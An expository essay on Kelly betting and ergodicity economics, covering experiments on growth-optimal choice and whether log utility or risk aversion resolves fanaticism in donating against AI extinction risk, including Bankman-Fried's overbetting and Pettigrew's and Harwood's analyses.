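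Doctor and colleagues also give a case where the growth rate is a bad guide. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent at the end. Each round of process B has a one in 10,000 chance of dividing wealth by 10 to the power of 200,000, and otherwise multiplies it by ten. B has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, but A has the higher growth rate because the rare loss in B is so extreme.

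Over a long enough game, B's disaster would almost certainly happen, and A would then leave the player with more money. Peters's rule is about the long run, so the example mainly shows that three rounds are too few for the rule to apply. The example is a bigger problem for log utility, which also favors A and is supposed to apply to games of any length.

Another difficulty is that people spend money along the way. Doctor and colleagues point out that people want to avoid temporary falls in income and to spend more while raising children. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, asks what the theory would recommend to someone who earns, spends and invests in youth, middle age and retirement. Standard economics can solve this problem given a utility function. Someone who literally maximized the growth of their wealth would never spend any of it. Peters and Adamou mention separate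 work on discounting, but their own model contains only wealth.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximization "with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters, published a *Reply* (2023). They took Ford and Kay to be saying that ergodicity economics works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and answered that uncertainty is large where their model applies.

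Both descriptions fit Peters's coin, but they apply to different quantities. For a Kelly bettor, the standard deviation of the growth rate is about 1.1 percentage points a round after 100 rounds and 0.11 after 10,000, so uncertainty about growth disappears in the long run, but uncertainty about wealth increases. Luck one standard deviation below average divides final wealth by about 3 after 100 rounds and by about 70,000 after 10,000. This is Markowitz's distinction again, and knowing that the growth rate is ergodic does not show that a person should value growth over wealth.

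Some recent work uses Peters's ideas without claiming that they make preferences unnecessary. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) applies them to game theory, and says that choosing between gambles requires knowing how the outcome affects the future, how much the player starts with, and personal preferences such as risk tolerance. *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (2025) revises a formal theory in which the sum of acceptable gambles is also acceptable. That rule fails when wealth compounds. With Peters's coin, for example, staking a quarter of one's wealth is attractive, but four such stakes on the same toss add up to the all-in bet, which loses money in the long run.

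### Experiments with two kinds of gamble

Toda calls the theory pseudoscience because, in his view, it makes almost no testable predictions. The one exception he allows is that investors should hold the Kelly amount of a risky asset. In a revised version of the same paper, Toda (2024) says Hulme and colleagues' reply still doesn't answer his question about spending. But Peters and Adamou make another prediction that an experiment can test. If people maximize growth, the same person should act as if risk neutral when gambles add or subtract fixed sums, and as if they had log utility when gambles multiply wealth.

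Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested whether people choose gambles that maximize the long-run growth of their wealth in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Eighteen people in Copenhagen started each of two days with about $155. Each day they learned how nine images changed their wealth, then made 312 choices between gambles built from those images. The images changed wealth by fixed amounts on one day and by fixed factors on the other. Participants were more risk averse on the day with fixed factors, and close to the level that growth maximization requires.

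Doctor and colleagues, who saw an early version, objected that the participants were paid only for ten randomly chosen gambles a day and did not see results as they played. Multiplication is harder to follow in one's head than addition, so participants may have been more cautious on the multiplicative day because they were less sure of the odds. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) later gave this explanation some support in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*. In their experiment, they found the increase in risk aversion only among people who had to decide under time pressure.

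In July 2026, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, published a larger test, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. They registered their analysis in advance and studied 58 people, none trained in finance or mathematics. This time the screen always displayed the participant's wealth, every choice changed it immediately, and the payout was proportional to final wealth. Each person made 160 choices per session, with 2.2 seconds for each.

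Growth maximization predicts a relative risk aversion of 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative one. The researchers' group estimates were 0.10 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 (95% interval 0.66 to 1.46). All 58 participants were more risk-averse in the multiplicative session. Differences in luck or in the variability of wealth did not explain the change.

This is good evidence that people adjust within minutes to the kind of gamble in front of them, but it is weaker evidence against expected utility theory. Skjold and colleagues tested a version of the theory in which a person applies one fixed utility function to each gamble as if it were the last, although the payout depended on the final total. Someone looking ahead to that total might care little about winning or losing 300 points early in the additive session if later rounds were likely to bring much more. A person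 with a fixed utility function could therefore seem less risk-averse in that session. That could account for a difference between the sessions, but it does not obviously explain why the estimates were so close to 0 and 1.

An experiment of this kind also cannot show that people *ought* to maximize growth, which is the claim Samuelson disputed. Personal attitudes to risk still played a part, since participants who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. Skjold and colleagues conclude that a complete theory of risk-taking must account for both circumstances and personality.

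## Whether Kelly reasoning answers fanaticism about AI risk

Some people give money to prevent an AI catastrophe because human extinction would also prevent all the good lives that might otherwise follow. If there could be enough of those lives, even a tiny chance of saving them outweighs almost anything else a donor could do. Critics call this reasoning fanatical. Kelly betting looks like an answer because Kelly bettors take risks willingly but put very little money on long shots.

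### A ceiling on long shots

The Kelly stake, as a fraction of wealth, is f* = p − q/b. Unless winning is certain, q/b is positive, so the stake is smaller than p, the probability of winning. A larger prize only brings the stake closer to p. On a one-in-a-trillion chance, a Kelly bettor with $10 billion would stake less than one cent, however large the prize. A risk-neutral bettor would stake the whole $10 billion if the prize were more than a trillion times the stake.

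StatsChat (2012), a New Zealand statistics blog, applied the Kelly rule to a Powerball draw in which a $1 bet had a 1 in 38 million chance of the top prize. Even if such bets returned twice their cost on average, the Kelly stake would be only about half the probability of winning, or about $1 for every $76 million of wealth. Kelly bettors also stake very little on unpopular lotto numbers, despite the large edge. Ziemba adds that a player would need millions of years to have a high chance of a large gain.

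This ceiling applies when the bettor can choose the size of the stake. Suppose instead that the stake is fixed, and someone with log utility can either pay half their wealth for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize or refuse. They should accept if the prize would multiply their wealth by a number with about 301,000 digits. A risk-neutral person would accept if it multiplied their wealth by about 500,000. Harwood derives the general version of this result in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*. His rule ranks gambles by their geometric average, which gives the same ranking as the expected logarithm when all outcomes are positive. He concludes that people who follow it are much less prone to fanaticism, though not immune.

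### Whose bankroll is at stake

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after he fraudulently used customers' money for trading. In a 2020 Twitter thread, he explained why he would bet more than the Kelly amount. Constantin quotes and criticizes the thread in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*. Bankman-Fried thought log utility was reasonable for people who spend money on themselves. He wanted to spend his on problems such as malaria, climate change and nuclear war, which would cost trillions of dollars to solve. Any sum he might win or lose was small by comparison, so he valued money almost linearly.

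This view had support in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* quotes 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the movement, summarizing its interview with Sam Bankman-Fried. According to the summary, a donor should prefer a 10% chance of giving away $15 billion to giving away $1 billion for certain. Bankman-Fried also told Stanford students that a well-chosen plan to earn money for charity would often have a median donation close to zero.

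This argument is partly right, because a donor's money is only part of what a cause has to spend, and the logarithm should apply to the total. Suppose the value of donations is the logarithm of everything the cause receives. The 10% chance of $15 billion is then better than a sure $1 billion if other donors give more than about $11.5 billion, and worse if they give less. Harwood shows more generally that when gains and losses are small compared with the total, maximizing the geometric average leads to the same choices as maximizing the expected value.

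Small donors still create a large risk if they all make the same bet. Suppose 1,000 donors each provide an equal share of a cause's money and stake all of it on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning. If they bet on separate coins, the cause will very probably end up with between 96% and 108% of its original money. If they all bet on one coin, the cause has a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried, whose fortune reached about $20 billion, was not a small donor in any case, and his customers had not agreed to share his risks.

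Constantin also doubts that donations on this scale have linear value. Twice as much money buys twice as many mosquito nets, but a fund that supports research or lobbying pays for the best projects first and then for weaker ones. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who expected this to happen with AI research labs too. This is a judgment without measurements behind it, but it greatly affects how much a donor should bet. If value is logarithmic in the field's total funding, a donor with $1 billion in a field that receives $200 million from everyone else needs a 75% chance of winning to justify a double-or-nothing bet with the whole sum. If the others give $100 billion, a 50.2% chance is enough.

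### Five times the Kelly stake

One bet in Bankman-Fried's thread has a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is just under 10% of the bankroll. He said that with $100,000 he would bet about $50,000, which is about five times the Kelly stake.

Betting double the Kelly stake cuts growth to about zero in games such as blackjack, where the edge is small. It does not do so in this game because the prize is so large compared with the stake, and growth stays positive up to a stake of about 62%. Ten typical bets, with one win and nine losses, multiply a Kelly bettor's money by about 390, and the money of someone who stakes half their money each time by about 10.

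Constantin argues that betting more than Kelly makes sense only for people who accept that they will almost surely go broke. That is true of someone who repeatedly stakes everything, but not of Bankman-Fried's bet. His larger stake would give up most of the available growth in exchange for a higher expected value, and on a single bet he would have a 90% chance of losing half his money.

### Prizes that grow faster than the logarithm

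Log utility gives the original St. Petersburg game a finite value because its prizes only double. Ziemba and MacLean describe a version with faster-growing prizes. Suppose the player wins e dollars if the first head comes on the first flip, e² on the second, e⁴ on the third and e⁸ on the fourth, with the exponent doubling each time. The sixth prize is already about $79 trillion. The logarithms of the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Every outcome therefore adds 1/2 to the expected logarithm, which is infinite. (The chapter prints only the first two prizes. If they continued with e³ and e⁴, the expected logarithm would be just 2.)

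With these larger prizes, a person with log utility is still fanatical. They would give up 99% of their wealth for a one-in-a-trillion chance to play this game, since a trillionth of an infinite value is still infinite.

Ziemba and MacLean mention two remedies. One, from a textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas, compares how fast wealth grows under one strategy relative to another. If the prizes scale with the stake, this brings back the ceiling, so the best stake on a one-in-a-trillion chance to play is less than a trillionth of the bettor's wealth. But staking 99% still ranks above staking nothing, so a bettor offered only those two options would stake 99%.

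The other remedy is to cap utility, so that no prize can be worth more than a certain amount. The cap works whether or not utility is logarithmic below it, so this remedy doesn't depend on Kelly's reasoning. Harwood points out that some extreme choices remain even with a cap. Someone whose situation is close to the worst possible may still give up half of what they have for a tiny chance of the best possible outcome.

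### Counting extinction as zero

The logarithm causes the opposite problem at the bottom of the scale. If the value of the world is the number of people in it, extinction has a value of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Harwood imagines two options. One is certain to reduce the population to 0.1% of its present size. The other has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of causing extinction and otherwise makes the population as large as anyone could want. Maximizing the geometric average means choosing the first option.

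A person who follows this rule will accept any loss short of extinction to reduce the risk of extinction by any amount. This is fanaticism in reverse, with a tiny chance of disaster outweighing everything else. Under this rule, people who already spend heavily on tiny reductions in AI risk should spend even more.

Every real option carries some risk of extinction, so every option has a geometric average of zero. To compare them, Harwood gives extinction a small positive value and lets it shrink toward zero. The option with the lower extinction risk then wins, whatever else it leads to. Fixing the value above zero makes trade-offs possible, but they depend on the value chosen. If extinction counts as one survivor out of 8 billion people, the rule allows up to a 3.0% risk of extinction in exchange for otherwise doubling the population. If it counts as a millionth of a survivor, the limit is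 1.9%.

The rule's recommendation can also depend on people the choice does not affect. Suppose 1,000 people will die unless someone acts. One option saves a single person for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of saving all 1,000. Counting only these people, the geometric average is higher for the certain rescue, although each of them is ten times more likely to survive under the gamble. Adding a million people who are safe either way reverses the ranking. Similarly, how much risk humanity should take could depend on whether there is life in a distant galaxy. Harwood partly defends this, since people might reasonably be more cautious if they knew that humanity was alone in the universe.

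The economist Charles Jones uses a logarithm without this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He applies it to each person's consumption and adds a constant for the value of being alive, so extinction has a utility of zero instead of minus infinity. In one example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Utility starts at 6, and each year of growth adds 0.1. The yearly risk reduces expected utility by 1% of its current level, so continuing is worthwhile until utility reaches 10, after 40 years. By then consumption is about 55 times higher, but the chance that humanity has died out is 33%. With a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, it is best to stop after about four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%.

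Log utility can rule out any risk of extinction or allow a one-in-three risk, depending on what quantity we apply it to and what value we assign to extinction. Kelly's argument is about money in repeated bets, and it doesn't determine either choice.

### Doubling the Earth

In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, provided the two Earths could not affect each other. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

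After ten rounds, there is a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise no Earths are left. The expected number of Earths is 1.22, so a risk-neutral player prefers ten rounds to none. The time-average argument relies on the fact that anyone who keeps playing will eventually lose everything. That is a reason against always accepting, but it doesn't apply to a single round, which humanity has a 51% chance of surviving.

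A Kelly bettor would like to stake 2% of the Earth on each round, but the game only allows staking all of it or nothing. The bettor therefore refuses to play, and would refuse even with a 99.9999% chance of winning. The reason is again that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which is true however many times the game is played.

Constantin's claim that the all-in player's winning scenarios have zero probability is true only of a game that never ends. Risk neutrality does have a related problem, though. If only the final number of Earths matters and there is no limit on rounds, the risk-neutral player has no best plan, because playing one more round is always better than stopping, but never stopping leaves nothing.

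Constantin suggests treating sufficiently improbable events as impossible. With a cutoff of one in a million, a player would turn down 21 rounds offered together, because the chance of surviving them all is about one in 1.4 million. But the same player could accept the rounds one at a time, since a 51% chance is well above the cutoff. The cutoff only helps if the player applies it to the whole series in advance.

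### A large risk and a small influence

Some AI researchers put the probability of a catastrophe from AI above 10%. People do not have to be fanatical to take a risk of that size seriously, since they insure their houses against much smaller ones. The charge of fanaticism fits better when someone donates because of the tiny chance that their own donation will prevent the catastrophe.

*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) gives an example of the reasoning that invites the charge of fanaticism. A donation for malaria nets has a 90% chance of saving ten children, each of whom would live another 70 years, so it adds 630 expected years of life. The same money given to prevent extinction lowers the risk by one in a million billion. But if humanity's future would contain 9 billion billion years of life, that donation adds 9,000 expected years.

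The size of the chance also depends on whose spending one considers. Suppose $10 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, with every dollar contributing equally. Each $1,000 donation then reduces the risk by one in a billion. A donor who would reject a single donation as a long shot might support the whole program of ten million such donations.

Kelly's ceiling does not limit this kind of spending. In the bets he studied, a larger stake wins a larger prize with the same probability. Money for prevention instead buys a higher probability of the same result. Suppose that spending a fraction f of one's wealth gives a probability of f/100 of multiplying the rest by M. The expected change in log wealth is

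log(1 − f) + (f/100) log M

If log M is greater than 100, this is highest at f = 1 − 100/log M. When log M is 200, the best stake is half of one's wealth, for only a 0.5% chance of winning. As M grows, the best stake approaches all of one's wealth. The logarithm still strongly restrains the stake, because a log M of 200 is a prize of about 10⁸⁷ times one's remaining wealth. But the rule that the stake must be smaller than the probability of winning no longer holds.

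### Where risk aversion leads

Using a logarithm is only one way to be averse to risk. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, gives an unusual argument for considering others. He discusses longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that most improve the far future. Its defenders usually add up the value of all future lives and compare options by their expected totals, but these expected values may not exist.

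Wilkinson uses the Pasadena game as an illustration. Its outcomes are worth 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. They contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value, and the sum depends on the order of addition. If the future resembles this game, expected value cannot rank any options. Some risk-averse theories can, but they might undermine longtermism. Wilkinson instead proposes an extension of expected value theory that preserves the case for longtermism. Log utility could not simply replace expected value here, because a future with more suffering than happiness has a negative value, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

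Pettigrew asks what risk aversion would recommend about extinction. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which leaves the values of outcomes unchanged but gives more weight to the worse ones. In his example, he raises the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird and a 50% chance of seeing none is worth as much as seeing about 35 for certain.

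Pettigrew then compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long, happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to end humanity painlessly. He gives a long happy future a probability of one in a million and a long miserable one a probability of one in a billion, and assumes that the miserable future would be as bad as the happy one would be good. A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the happy future by three units. It also raises the chance of the miserable one by one unit, because the fund may secure a long future without making it happy. This donation maximizes expected value. With a power above 1.5, however, Pettigrew finds that giving nothing is better than donating to the fund, and that supporting the Quiet End Foundation is best.

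At a power of 1.5, a small change in the chance of the happy future counts only a thousandth as much as an equal change in the chance of the miserable one. An increase in the chance of the happy future therefore cannot make up for an increase a third as large in the chance of the miserable one. On Pettigrew's figures, a power of about 1.08 is enough to give his ranking. Someone with that power is barely risk-averse and would value the gamble on 100 species at about 47.

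The conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions, which he calls speculative. Art and science might add value to a happy future without a matching loss in a miserable one, and enough of this value would reverse the result. One could also reject Buchak's theory, perhaps because of this result. But the example shows that risk aversion does not always stop tiny probabilities from deciding everything. It reduces the influence of a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful future, but the decision then depends on a one-in-a-billion chance of a terrible one.

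Donors can also be averse to the risk that their own contribution makes no difference. In 2023, researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organization that compares ways of doing good, distinguished this aversion from the wish to avoid the worst outcomes. The wish to avoid the worst outcomes tends to favor work against extinction, at least for people who regard extinction as the worst outcome, while aversion to making no difference tends to count against such work. In Pettigrew's opening example, the donation for malaria nets has a 10% chance of achieving nothing, while the donation to prevent extinction is almost certain to achieve nothing.
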